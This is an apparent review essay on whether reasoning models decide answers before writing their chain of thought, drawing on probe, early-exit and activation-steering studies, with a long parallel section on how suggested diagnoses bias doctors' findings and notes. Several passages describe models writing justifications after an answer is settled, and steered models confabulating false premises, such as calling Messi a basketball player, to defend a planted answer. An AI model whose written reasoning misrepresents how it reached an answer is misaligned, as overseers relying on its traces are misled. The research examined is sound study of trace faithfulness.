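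In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. The trace for the New World Order question was one of these. The researchers had the monitor mark every step where the model reconsidered, backtracked or announced a sudden insight. Reconsiderations made up 1.5% of steps in the 215 high-confidence traces and 3.3% in the rest. All three kinds together made up 2.0% and 4.5% of steps, respectively, and the ratio was similar for GPT-OSS.

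A "wait" or "let me reconsider" is therefore some evidence that the model is unsure, but not strong evidence about any single trace, since a model that has already settled on its answer still makes such a remark about once every fifty steps. These remarks also don't reliably mark shifts in the probe's reading. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift as in stretches without one. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed substantially when the researchers used a window of a different length.

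If a model has settled on its answer, stopping it early should not lower its accuracy. Boppana and colleagues tested this by ending each trace as soon as the probe's confidence passed a set threshold and taking the probe's answer. With a 95% threshold on MMLU, they kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and used 80% fewer tokens. With an 80% threshold on GPQA-Diamond, they also kept 97% of the accuracy but used only 30% or 40% fewer tokens (the paper gives both figures). The small loss in accuracy is a reason not to treat high confidence as proof that the answer is settled. On the Python question, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that the model later dropped, so a 90% threshold would have returned the wrong answer.

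### Following the answer sentence by sentence

Researchers can also find this point without using activations, by checking when the model's answer last changes. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* tested several small and medium-sized open models this way, forcing an answer after every sentence of their reasoning traces. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries. The model wrote another 760 tokens, on average, after its last change.

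The 32% is an average over very different tasks, so it depends on the mix of tasks tested. When Qwen3-4B had to choose a software tool for a request, reasoning almost never changed the choice it would have made without it. Reasoning changed the answer in roughly a third of cases on multiple-choice questions, and in about three quarters on math problems with a numeric answer.

These figures also depend on what counts as a change. The math traces contained more than three brief flips each, in which the forced answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences. The researchers treated these as noise and counted a new answer only if it persisted, which reduced the average number of switches on math problems from 7.15 to 1.64. This seems sensible, although a brief flip could also reflect a real alternative that the model considered and rejected.

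Researchers can identify the last change only once the trace is complete, because an answer that has held for twenty sentences may still change at the twenty-first. The method also shows only that the answer stayed the same through the text the model wrote. A different text, such as one with a planted mistake, might have changed it.

The pattern is less clear on harder questions than on Boppana and colleagues' two exams. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the model answered 73% correctly, and its answer never changed in 27% of traces. On GPQA-Diamond, it answered 56% correctly, and 44% of its answers never changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, it answered only 5% correctly, but 49% of its answers never changed. A model that can't solve a question can apparently guess at once and keep that guess, so a low score does not guarantee that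 the reasoning contributes to the answer. Whether it contributes seems to depend on whether the question has steps that the model can carry out only in writing.

Scalena and colleagues looked for the sentence at which the model settles on its answer. They ran three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond, forced an answer after each sentence, and recorded the probability the model gave it. They kept only traces where the model had been wrong without reasoning and had become much more confident by the end, which excluded questions like the New World Order one.

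In most of these traces, confidence jumped at a single sentence rather than building gradually. Scalena and colleagues call this sentence the commitment boundary. They define it as the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, so every trace has one, but in mathematics traces from GPT-OSS 20B that rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In many traces, the model had some confidence in one or more wrong answers before it reached the boundary. Those traces were over twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer. When the model attempted the same problem again, it tended to pass through the same wrong answers, so they seem to result from the problem rather than from chance.

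The jump came well before the end of the trace. Google's Gemma 4 typically reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens, depending on the task, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. The timing varied more between model families than between tasks, which Scalena and colleagues contrast with Boppana and colleagues' emphasis on difficulty. The two results are compatible because the groups studied different traces. Difficulty may largely determine whether a model has its answer before it starts to write. When a model has to work the answer out, how long it keeps writing afterward may depend mostly on its training.

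To test whether the text after the boundary matters, the researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning traces on competition mathematics problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed the same share after it. When they changed half the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

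The comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion. In the first condition they deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had only damaged reasoning to use, while in the second it still had an intact derivation. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. That fits the text the model actually wrote, which barely changed its confidence, but a sufficiently garbled version of that text overturned more than a quarter of the answers.

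### Sums that the model works out on the page

The clearest evidence that some written reasoning is real comes from arithmetic, where researchers know what the intermediate results should be. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, gave models small puzzles such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. Finding B takes one operation and finding A takes two. They trained a separate probe for each combination of text position, layer and variable, and noted where the probes first became accurate.

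In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes could identify the value of B with 99.7% accuracy before the model had written anything. For A, their highest accuracy at that stage was 54.7%, and accuracy reached 100% only while the model was writing out its steps. Swapping the order of the two equations did not change this pattern, so it depended on the number of operations and not on which variable came first. In a longer puzzle, accuracy before the trace was 99.8% for the variable that took one operation, 49.0% for the one that took two, and 25.1% for the one that took three. Other models with between 3 and 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) behaved similarly.

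Kudo and colleagues then checked whether the model used the value of B that it had computed in advance. In a puzzle where B was 2 + 4, they replaced the relevant activations with those from a twin puzzle where B was 2 + 3. The model went on to write that B was 5, and its final answer matched the twin puzzle's in all 2,000 tests. But when they made it keep the original written steps, with B equal to 6, the final answer matched the text every time. So the early value of B affected the answer by determining what the model wrote. Even when a probe can read an answer early, the written steps may still change it.

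These puzzles are tiny, and the models were copying a fixed format from examples in the prompt. Dalton used additions of up to six digits and let the model write its reasoning freely, comparing three stages in the training of Olmo-3. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points after the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but gave no statistically significant gain at the two earlier stages. Dalton also gave each version of the model the traces written by the others. Traces from the fully trained version helped all three, which suggests that the benefit came from the text itself and not just from how one version used it.

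Dalton also blocked the model from looking back at selected parts of its trace. At the two later stages of training, blocking a line that applied a carry or split up a number disturbed the model's later predictions more than blocking a restatement of the problem. These lines are good candidates for load-bearing steps, which are steps that would change the final answer if removed or altered. The disturbance score doesn't quite establish that they are load-bearing, because it also counts effects on later reasoning that leave the answer intact. This matters because, at the middle stage, the model was about as sensitive to its carry lines as the final version but gained much less accuracy from writing them.

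### Are the most useful traces the least informative?

The evidence so far suggests that traces become more genuine when a task needs written steps. Boppana and colleagues found this with science questions, and Kudo and colleagues found it with sums. But Li and colleagues report nearly the opposite, that traces tend to match a model's internal state least on the tasks where writing helps most. If so, overseers could rely least on traces for the tasks where models most need them.

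Li and colleagues studied nine open models on seven sets of questions. At each step of a trace, they checked whether the logit lens gave the correct answer more than 30% probability and whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. The researchers classed 58.0% of the mismatches they detected as "confabulated steps", in which the model has already committed to an answer and goes on writing. The term refers to this timing, so a confabulated step need not contain anything false.

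They then compared this agreement with how much written reasoning raised accuracy, across 35 combinations of model and task. The correlation was −0.42, so agreement tended to be lower where reasoning helped more.

That correlation depends on one of the seven tasks, ProsQA, which asks a model to find its way through a network of made-up categories (every wumpus is an impus, and so on). The models got almost nothing right without written reasoning and over 94% right with it, and agreement was below 35%. When Li and colleagues left ProsQA out, the correlation became +0.09, indistinguishable from zero. They regard ProsQA as the clearest example of the trade-off rather than an outlier, and they acknowledge how much the result depends on it. But a correlation that depends on one task is weak support for a general rule.

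The ProsQA result is also strange, because the model could hardly ever answer such questions directly, yet in one trace the lens gave the correct answer a probability of more than 80% from the first step. The model then wrote over thirty more steps. The lens may have been responding to a fragment shared by many of the made-up words. When Li and colleagues removed the supposed answer from the model's activations, one trace lost the final letter of both "impus" and "wumpus", as if they had removed something common to the whole family of words. This explanation is only a guess, but the problem is known. Scalena and colleagues discarded traces in which two different answers began with the same token, because a reading of that token can't tell them apart.

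A second difficulty, which affects every task, is that both of Li and colleagues' questions concern the correct answer rather than the one the model ends up giving. Suppose a model fixes on a wrong option in its first sentence and defends it for a page. The lens finds no sign of the correct answer and the text never mentions it, so every step counts as agreement and the model gets a perfect score, even though this is the most troubling form of answer-first reasoning.

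Something like this probably happened on GPQA-Diamond, where agreement ranged from 70% to 81%. In a separate check on 40 of its questions, Llama 3.1 8B got none right at first, although its agreement on that set was 78%. Much of that agreement presumably came from steps where the correct answer was absent. This can't explain all of the agreement, because two models had higher agreement on questions they got right. Still, it means the high agreement on GPQA-Diamond doesn't confirm Boppana and colleagues' finding, even though it seems to support it. Their probes predicted the model's own final answer, which is the right target for finding when a model settles on its answer.

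The 58% figure may also include steps where the model had not yet settled on an answer. A step counts as confabulated if the two replies disagree and the lens reading has barely changed since the previous step, even if the reading is low. If a trace copies out all the options, the correct answer is in the text from then on, and a model that does not yet favor it will produce a series of mismatches with low, flat readings. On MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, the correct answer usually appeared in the text before the lens detected it. In a sample of 314 traces, Li and colleagues found that the readings during confabulated steps were mostly high and that the committed answer never changed, so the label fits those cases. It is less clear how many of the 168,302 mismatches resemble them.

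Their strongest evidence comes from cutting traces short and forcing the model to answer. If a confabulated step adds nothing, the model should do as well when stopped there as when stopped a step or two away. It did better at the confabulated step, by 2.8 percentage points overall. Some advantage is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the confabulated step at which the correct answer had its highest probability. The differences between tasks are more informative. The advantage was about 8 points on logical deduction and on tracking shuffled objects, 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, and zero on GPQA-Diamond and a set of mathematics problems. Li and colleagues infer that on the last two the model was often still computing its answer at these points, which is roughly what Boppana and colleagues would predict.

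So the conflict mostly disappears. The correlation comes from one task, and the measure behind it cannot detect when a model settles early on a wrong answer. A more modest point still holds, and Scalena and colleagues support it with better evidence. Their models needed written reasoning on every question but kept writing long after they had the answer, so the later part of a trace can be unnecessary even when the earlier part is essential.

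### Larger models and smaller ones

If models settle early on answers they can recall, larger models should do so more often, because they can recall more. Boppana and colleagues tested this on MMLU with the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and four smaller models trained to imitate it. In the full model, the probe was accurate almost from the first step. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, it began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The smaller models also had a smaller gap between probe and monitor early in the trace.

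The three models in between complicate this. Their best probes had similar results, even though the largest model had more than four times as many parameters as the smallest. In two of the models, the probes failed in most layers, possibly because of unstable training. A poor result could mean either that the probe is weak or that the model hasn't yet decided.

Other studies find only a weak trend with model size, or none. In Kudo and colleagues' puzzles, larger models tended to work out the two-operation variable slightly sooner. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports no consistent effect of size among its models. Size can hardly explain the variation in Li and colleagues' agreement scores. On MMLU-Pro, the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 90%, 19% and 90%. This swing looks more like an artifact of how the measure handles each model's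 answers than a difference in when the models decide.

Size probably matters mainly because it affects what a model can do without writing. One model may recall the answer to a question that another has to derive at length, so how hard GPQA-Diamond is depends on the model. The finding that it produced genuine reasoning applies to the version of DeepSeek-R1 released in May 2025. A much stronger model might answer many of the questions before writing anything. Researchers would have to run the probes again to find out, and for most of the strongest models, only the companies that own them can do that.

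## How a diagnosis in mind changes the findings doctors report

To find out whether a model depends on its written reasoning, researchers alter the text and check whether the answer changes. With doctors, they have mostly done the reverse, suggesting a diagnosis and checking whether the doctor reports different findings. Doctors often do, so a list of signs can be weaker evidence for a diagnosis than it looks. When a dermatologist points out a ragged edge, a listener can't tell whether she would have called it ragged if she hadn't already been thinking of melanoma.

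### Doubtful chest X-rays

*The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1992) reports three experiments on bronchiolitis, a viral infection that inflames the small airways of very young children. Radiologists look for five features on the chest X-ray: overinflated lungs, thickened airway walls, streaks near the root of the lung, collapsed areas, and air spaces full of fluid or pus. None is unique to bronchiolitis, and even experts agree only moderately about whether a given X-ray shows them.

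In the first experiment, three expert pediatric radiologists in Toronto read 50 films twice, a week apart. Half the films came from children with bronchiolitis and half from healthy children. The researchers gave no information about the patients and did not ask for a diagnosis. The radiologists only marked each feature as present, absent or equivocal.

The three radiologists each read 50 films twice, and in half of the 150 pairs of readings, the radiologist changed her mind about three or more features. Her changes also tended to go in the same direction, either toward bronchiolitis or toward health. If she had judged each feature separately, she might have seen new streaks in a doubtful film on the second reading but no longer seen thickened walls. In the 16 pairs where all five features changed, they all changed in the same direction 14 times, while independent changes would do that about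 once. In the 25 pairs where four features changed, all four changed in the same direction 20 times, while independent changes would do that about three times.

The radiologists had apparently formed an overall impression of each film, without being asked to, and judged the doubtful features to fit it. All three changed their readings in both directions, which is evidence against the explanation that they were stricter in one week than in the other. A change in strictness would also make features change together, but each radiologist's changes should then have been mostly in one direction.

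In the second experiment, the researchers supplied the impression themselves. They picked 26 ambiguous films, 12 from children with bronchiolitis and 14 from healthy children, and gave them to four experts. Each film reached two of the experts with a note that mentioned fever, cough and rapid breathing, and the other two with a note describing a well child who needed an X-ray before an operation. To keep the notes believable, the researchers mixed in 24 clear films with notes that matched them. On average, the experts reported any given feature on the following shares of the ambiguous films:

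| Films from | Note suggesting bronchiolitis | Note suggesting health |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy children | 28% | 14% |
| Children with bronchiolitis | 32% | 34% |

With the suggestive note, the experts found twice as many features in the films of healthy children. The note seems to have made little difference to what they found in the films of sick children, though the count rose slightly, from 1.50 features per film to 1.79. Norman and colleagues are cautious about this contrast between healthy and sick children, which was statistically significant when they analyzed the features individually but not when they counted features per film.

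The overall effect, about half a feature per film, is better supported. It weakened (p = 0.09) when the researchers left out equivocal marks, so part of it may reflect how readily the experts hedged. In the third experiment, four first-year residents read the same films, and the notes influenced them about as much as they had influenced the experts, whether or not the researchers counted equivocal marks. The experts read clear films better than the residents did, but misleading notes still influenced them.

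It's hard to say whether the suggestive note led the radiologists to report more features or the healthy one led them to report fewer. Norman and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. Half the films came from sick children and the form listed only signs of bronchiolitis, so the radiologists were probably looking for the disease unless a note gave them a reason not to.

### What a reported sign is worth

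Suppose a pediatrician sends a feverish, coughing child for an X-ray, and the radiologist reports overinflated lungs. The pediatrician would like to treat this as new evidence, and the table allows a rough estimate of how much it is worth. When the note suggested health, the experts reported a feature on 34% of the sick children's films and 14% of the healthy children's, so a reported feature multiplied the odds of bronchiolitis by 34/14, or about 2.4. When the note suggested bronchiolitis, the factor was only 32/28, or about 1.1. (The counts per film give 2.2 and 1.3.)

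If the pediatrician thought bronchiolitis was 50% likely before the X-ray, a factor of 2.4 would raise the probability to 71%, and a factor of 1.1 would raise it to only 53%. She has already taken the fever and cough into account, so she counts them twice if the radiologist also relied on them to read the film. These numbers come from a few readers and from films that the researchers chose because they were difficult. The loss would be much smaller on a clear film.

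Norman and colleagues defend the use of such notes, because many apparent signs have innocent causes that only the context can reveal. A heart can look enlarged because the patient was standing at an angle. A borderline level of creatinine, a substance in the blood that can indicate kidney disease, means different things depending on the patient's build and diet and on whether she is pregnant. Radiologists who find a tumor can often go back to an earlier film that had seemed normal and see the tumor beginning. Part of an expert's skill is knowing which irregularities to take seriously, and she can't judge that by looking at each one in isolation.

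On the ambiguous films, the experts' ratings did not distinguish sick children from healthy ones, so the note was probably the best evidence they had. Outside an experiment, such notes are usually true. Most of the earlier studies that Norman and colleagues review found that an accurate history helped radiologists detect more real abnormalities, though some also found a few more false alarms.

An expectation can also help doctors notice what is in front of them. Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman (2000) tested this in *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, using head-and-shoulders photographs, three quarters of them from textbooks, that each showed a key sign of the patient's disease. Experts and students both became about 20% more accurate when someone described the signs to them. The signs were plainly visible, so both groups must have been missing many of them.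 When the researchers suggested the correct diagnosis, both groups reported more of the signs, because they became better at detecting signs that were there, not more willing to report signs in general.

These signs may have been obvious only to people who knew what they were looking for. Another group of doctors had rated them as unambiguous, but Hannah and Brooks (2006) point out in *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli* that those doctors may have known or guessed the diagnosis at the time.

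Doctors can properly use context to decide whether a doubtful sign is real. But it is a mistake to then count the context and the sign as separate pieces of evidence, and a reader who sees only the finished list of findings has no way to avoid it.

### When the suggestion is wrong

Vicki LeBlanc, a psychologist who worked with Norman and Brooks, found that doctors mostly don't look again when the context turns out to be mistaken. This makes using context this way less safe than it would be if they did.

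In *Effect of a Diagnostic Suggestion on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2001), LeBlanc, Norman and Brooks showed medical students and residents textbook photographs of patients with fairly well-known diseases, such as lupus and stomach cancer. The researchers first asked them how plausible a particular diagnosis was, either the correct one or a believable alternative. According to Hannah and Brooks, merely having to consider a diagnosis shifted the probability of accepting it by 20% to 70%. The signs participants reported shifted in the same direction.

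In her doctoral thesis, *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features* (2000), LeBlanc used photographs and ECGs to show that a suggested diagnosis changed which signs people reported and how they interpreted ambiguous ones. She then tried to undo the effect, for example by making the suggestion less credible or proposing a rival diagnosis afterward. These measures had a large effect on participants' conclusions but only a small one on the signs they reported, and participants did not go back and reinterpret the evidence when they heard the rival diagnosis.

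This could cause trouble when a doctor changes her mind. If a colleague persuades her that the patient has a different disease, she may correct the diagnosis but leave her list of findings as it was. The next doctor to read the chart then can't tell from it that she chose those findings partly because she had the old diagnosis in mind.

Even a weak belief in a diagnosis seems to produce the effect. In her master's thesis, *The Effects of Manipulating the Degree of Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis* (1996), LeBlanc varied how strongly novices believed in a diagnosis. Those who had it in mind reported more of its features than those who did not, however strongly they believed it. Naming the alternatives doesn't help much. In *Limiting the playing field* (2004), LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues taught beginners ten ECG diagnoses and then gave them new tracings, each with a suggested diagnosis. Some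 students heard that the answer was one of three named possibilities, and others that it could be any of the ten. The suggestion influenced both groups' reports about equally. A cardiologist might resist a bad suggestion more easily, though, because beginners have little else to go on.

Hannah and Brooks tested whether this effect depends on the messiness of real patients. They invented four species of animals with clear features and a simple rule: an animal belongs to a species if it has at least two of that species' three characteristic features. After training, participants saw new animals. Before showing each one, the researchers asked participants how likely it was to belong to a certain species. Some animals had one misleading part, such as the exact legs participants had seen on another species.

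The effect was still there. Participants who saw these exact copies, and who later described their method as a list of features rather than a count, chose the misleading species 34% of the time when the researchers had suggested it and 21% of the time when the researchers had suggested the right one. Hannah and Brooks think these participants were recognizing parts they had seen before instead of applying the rule. If doctors do the same, even a clear sign can mislead them when it looks like something they remember from the suggested disease.

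Suggested diagnoses also influence what doctors tell their colleagues. In an experiment by van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2011), 38 internal medicine residents read four written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, and listed the findings they would mention to a supervisor. They reported 39% of the findings that supported the suggested diagnosis but only 25% of those that supported the alternative, and this imbalance appeared whether or not they had accepted the suggestion. Some of it could be innocent, since a resident who has rejected a diagnosis might well tell her supervisor which findings supported it. But the supervisor would still be judging the case from a selection of findings slanted toward the suggested diagnosis.

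### Confidence and the search for more evidence

A doctor with a diagnosis in mind also has to decide what else to ask and when to stop. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, tested whether family doctors would search more widely if they saw a list of possible diagnoses early on. The list had no consistent effect. The doctors' confidence in their first idea predicted what they did next much better than whether they had seen the list.

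In the second of three online experiments, 248 doctors in England read a short description of a patient with chest pain or constipation. They gave a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. They could then ask for up to seven more facts, such as the family history, and rated how strongly each one supported their diagnosis. The researchers had written these facts to be uninformative. For each extra point of initial certainty, doctors requested about 8% fewer facts, rated the ones they saw about half a point more supportive, and had 32% lower odds of changing their diagnosis. More certain doctors were also less likely to change their diagnosis in the other two experiments.

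Kourtidis and colleagues conclude that high certainty led to the narrower search and the biased ratings. But they measured certainty and did not control it, and a doctor with good reason to be sure should ask for less information and change her mind less often. The generous ratings look more like bias, since an uninformative fact shouldn't support any diagnosis. However, the facts were not as neutral as the researchers intended. In the constipation case, doctors who had not seen the list rated them 7.3 on average when the description pointed to irritable bowel syndrome, and 3.2 when it pointed to bowel cancer. That difference is reasonable if one of the facts is the absence of blood in the stool. The researchers adjusted for the seriousness of the diagnosis, which removes part of this problem. Some people may also give high numbers on every scale.

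Still, other research has found similar results. *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* (Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer, 2014) describes the tendency to interpret new information in favor of an emerging judgment as a robust finding that researchers have also measured in doctors. LeBlanc's finding that strength of belief hardly matters need not contradict this. She studied whether people report a sign at all, whereas Kourtidis and colleagues asked how much a known fact counted. Confidence may have more influence on how much a fact counts than on whether people report a sign.

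The list could even make doctors less likely to change their diagnosis. Of those who saw their own diagnosis on it, 9.4% changed their minds, compared with 18% of those who saw no list. These doctors may have taken the listing as confirmation. In the third experiment, the researchers removed the most likely diagnosis from the list, and 18.9% of a new group of doctors changed their minds, about the same as with no list.

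Doctors can consider fewer diagnoses and still reach the right one. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave medical interns six referral letters from family doctors. Two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two suggested a wrong one, and two suggested none. The interns came up with 1.85 possible diagnoses per case with no suggestion, 1.52 after a correct suggestion and 1.42 after a wrong one. Their accuracy, confidence and speed did not differ significantly across the three conditions.

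The main analysis included only 39 interns, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on accuracy. The researchers also asked for alternative diagnoses only after the interns had diagnosed all six cases, so the number of alternatives they gave may partly reflect what they could think of afterward. Staal and colleagues suggest that the interns resisted the wrong suggestions because they had too little experience to rely on recognition and had to reason through each case.

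More experienced doctors did worse in a similar test. Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012), in *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, gave residents 75 seconds to agree or disagree with a suggested diagnosis. The residents accepted about 80% of the correct suggestions. They also accepted about 41% of the wrong ones according to their scores, or 52% according to the paper's discussion. In a pilot study, 15 other participants had 75 seconds to diagnose the same cases without a suggestion. They named the correct diagnosis in about 82% of the cases that were later paired with a wrong suggestion. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis should be easier than naming the right one, so the suggestions probably misled some residents who could have solved the case on their own.

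### Premature closure

Many doctors regard premature closure as the typical diagnostic mistake. Their main evidence is *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon's review of 100 cases, in which it was the most common single cause. The cases came from autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, and 33 patients died. The reviewers identified contributing causes in 93 cases, with an average of almost six per case. Faults in the doctor's thinking contributed to 74% of the errors, and organizational faults, such as poor procedures or communication, contributed to 65%. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause.

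The reviewers defined premature closure as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Almost any doctor who settles on a wrong diagnosis has done that, so the label adds little beyond the fact that the diagnosis was wrong. Premature closure would explain more if doctors stopped early in most of their errors and seldom when they were right. The review had no correct diagnoses for comparison, and experienced doctors often rightly stop early on routine cases.

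The label also doesn't distinguish between the ways a doctor can come to stop. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) describes two. In anchoring, a doctor gives too much weight to the first thing she learns. In confirmation bias, she looks for evidence that supports her hypothesis and interprets doubtful evidence in its favor. Both leave her with her original diagnosis, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which one occurred.

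The experiments with X-rays and photographs suggest how a careful doctor might settle on a diagnosis too early without ignoring any findings. The diagnosis she has in mind affects what she sees, so by the time she weighs the findings, the doubtful ones already seem to support it. Urging her to consider all the findings would then do little good, because she may honestly believe she already has.

### What doctors' explanations and notes leave out

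Doctors may not notice this happening, in which case they can't warn their colleagues about it. In the psychology paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

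Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices much as an outside observer would, by applying general beliefs about what makes someone choose a thing. Such an explanation is right when the belief happens to fit the case. Doctors have especially good beliefs to apply, because they learned from textbooks which signs should lead to which diagnosis. A doctor can sincerely give the textbook reasons for a diagnosis even if she made it because the patient resembled one she saw last month.

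Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a lot about what they are thinking, though not about what caused it. So a doctor can correctly recall that she was worried about a patient's heart from the start, but still be wrong about whether the worry changed what she heard through the stethoscope.

Written notes have other problems, most of them unrelated to introspection. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared what nine emergency medicine residents did during 180 patient visits with what they wrote in their notes. The residents had agreed to be observed and audio-recorded but thought the study was about how they spent their time. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the body systems that the notes listed as covered in questions about symptoms, and observers confirmed 53.2% of the documented physical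 examinations that an observer could have verified.

The first figure depends partly on a stock phrase. In 97 of 177 notes, the resident wrote that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have asked about all 14. Without those statements, the recordings confirmed 54.2%. The researchers also gave the residents the benefit of the doubt, for instance by counting a question toward whichever system would raise the total.

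Berdahl and colleagues note that US payment rules have tied doctors' fees to what they document since 1995, and that electronic records can fill in standard text automatically. The residents' notes were also much more accurate about the problem that brought the patient in. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region, but 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. So a reader can put a fair amount of trust in the part of the note about the main complaint. The normal findings elsewhere are much less reliable, yet a reader might use them to rule out a disease that the first doctor hadn't considered.

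Experienced doctors' notes contain such errors too. In a 2020 study, Saul Weiner and colleagues sent actors with hidden recorders to 36 physicians, who took them for ordinary patients. Across 105 visits, the notes included 181 findings that the recordings contradicted and left out 455 that belonged there. *Study design and ethical considerations related to using direct observation* (2020), which describes a similar comparison, recommends that researchers studying doctors' behavior not rely on notes alone. Graber and colleagues worked from records and, when they could get them, interviews with the doctors, so they would have had trouble detecting a finding that a doctor reported only because she already had a diagnosis in mind.

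## What models write once the answer is settled, and the errors that result

Researchers who want a doctor to defend a wrong diagnosis have to suggest it to her, and she may realize it is wrong. With a language model, they can push the activations directly toward an answer that nothing in the question supports, then read what the model writes to defend that answer.

### Planting an answer

Cox and colleagues did this with five small models, which had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. They asked yes-or-no questions of four kinds: whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from a few premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before the model had written any reasoning. They averaged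 these activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is a direction that points from a typical "no" to a typical "yes". For a new question with activations x, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between x and w, so a high score predicts "yes". The prompts shuffled whether option A or B meant "yes", so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

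The researchers rated each probe by its AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms and social questions, and above 0.9 on sports for every model except the smallest Qwen (0.808). On logical deduction it ranged from 0.688 to 0.878. Written reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, so the models were presumably still working out many of those answers as they wrote.

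To find out whether w affects the answer, the researchers added it to the activations at every token after the prompt:

x′ = x + αw

α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes toward "no". They took questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it toward the wrong answer. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. They needed this control because a badly disrupted model answers at random, which would flip about half of its yes-or-no answers.

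Steering along w flipped more answers than the random control for every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random steering flipped fewer of their answers. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an earlier abstract of the same work, reported a flip rate of over 50%. The later paper says only that steering often flips answers. That wording is safer because the rate depends heavily on how strongly the researchers steered.

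### False premises and conclusions that don't follow

Cox and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge the traces that led to wrong answers. Its two checks, on the premises and on the conclusion, gave four possible results:

| | Answer follows | Answer does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| **At least one premise false** | Confabulation | Hallucination |

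In one question, the model had to judge whether a sentence linking the soccer player Lionel Messi to basketball was plausible. Without steering, it started from a true premise and correctly answered no. When steered with α set to 8, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered yes. This is confabulation because the answer follows from a false premise.

Another question described a fruit stand where limes were the cheapest fruit, and asked whether it was plausible that limes were the cheapest. The steered model repeated that limes were the cheapest but answered no, which is an example of non-entailment. A reader can catch this error without knowing anything about fruit, but needs to know who Messi is to catch the error about him.

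These two failures were less common than the examples suggest. The researchers had the judge classify 200 traces twice to check its consistency. In the first round, it labeled 47 as confabulations, 40 as non-entailments and 108 as hallucinations, in which the premises were false and the answer didn't follow from them either. It gave 81.5% of the traces the same label in the second round. Hallucinations became more common as the steering got stronger, so many of the flipped answers probably came from models that the steering had partly broken.

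Confabulation is harder to explain as damage. A damaged model might write many false things about Messi, but only a few of them would make the sentence plausible. Steering might still have first changed what the model retrieved about Messi, and the model might then have reasoned from that wrong fact to its answer. Cox and colleagues reply that in cases of non-entailment the answer changed although the written premises stayed correct, so the text can't have caused the change. But they acknowledge that they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so steering may have changed the answer directly. Stopping the steering just before the answer would help settle this.

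### How firmly models hold these answers

The early answers were also easier to overturn than one would expect from the probe scores. Reasoning with a planted mistake flipped most answers about anachronisms, 18% to 40% of answers on logical deduction, and 10% to 38% on social questions. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that models in such tests may just copy the answer stated at the end of the altered text. But Cox and colleagues had told the model that wrote the mistakes not to state an answer, so the models they tested must have responded to the reasoning itself.

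The results may not apply to models trained to reason at length. In GPT-OSS 20B, the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering flipped hardly any more answers than the control. *ChainSearch* (2026) likewise found that probes could detect whether a model's arithmetic reasoning was correct, but steering along the same direction brought no consistent improvement.

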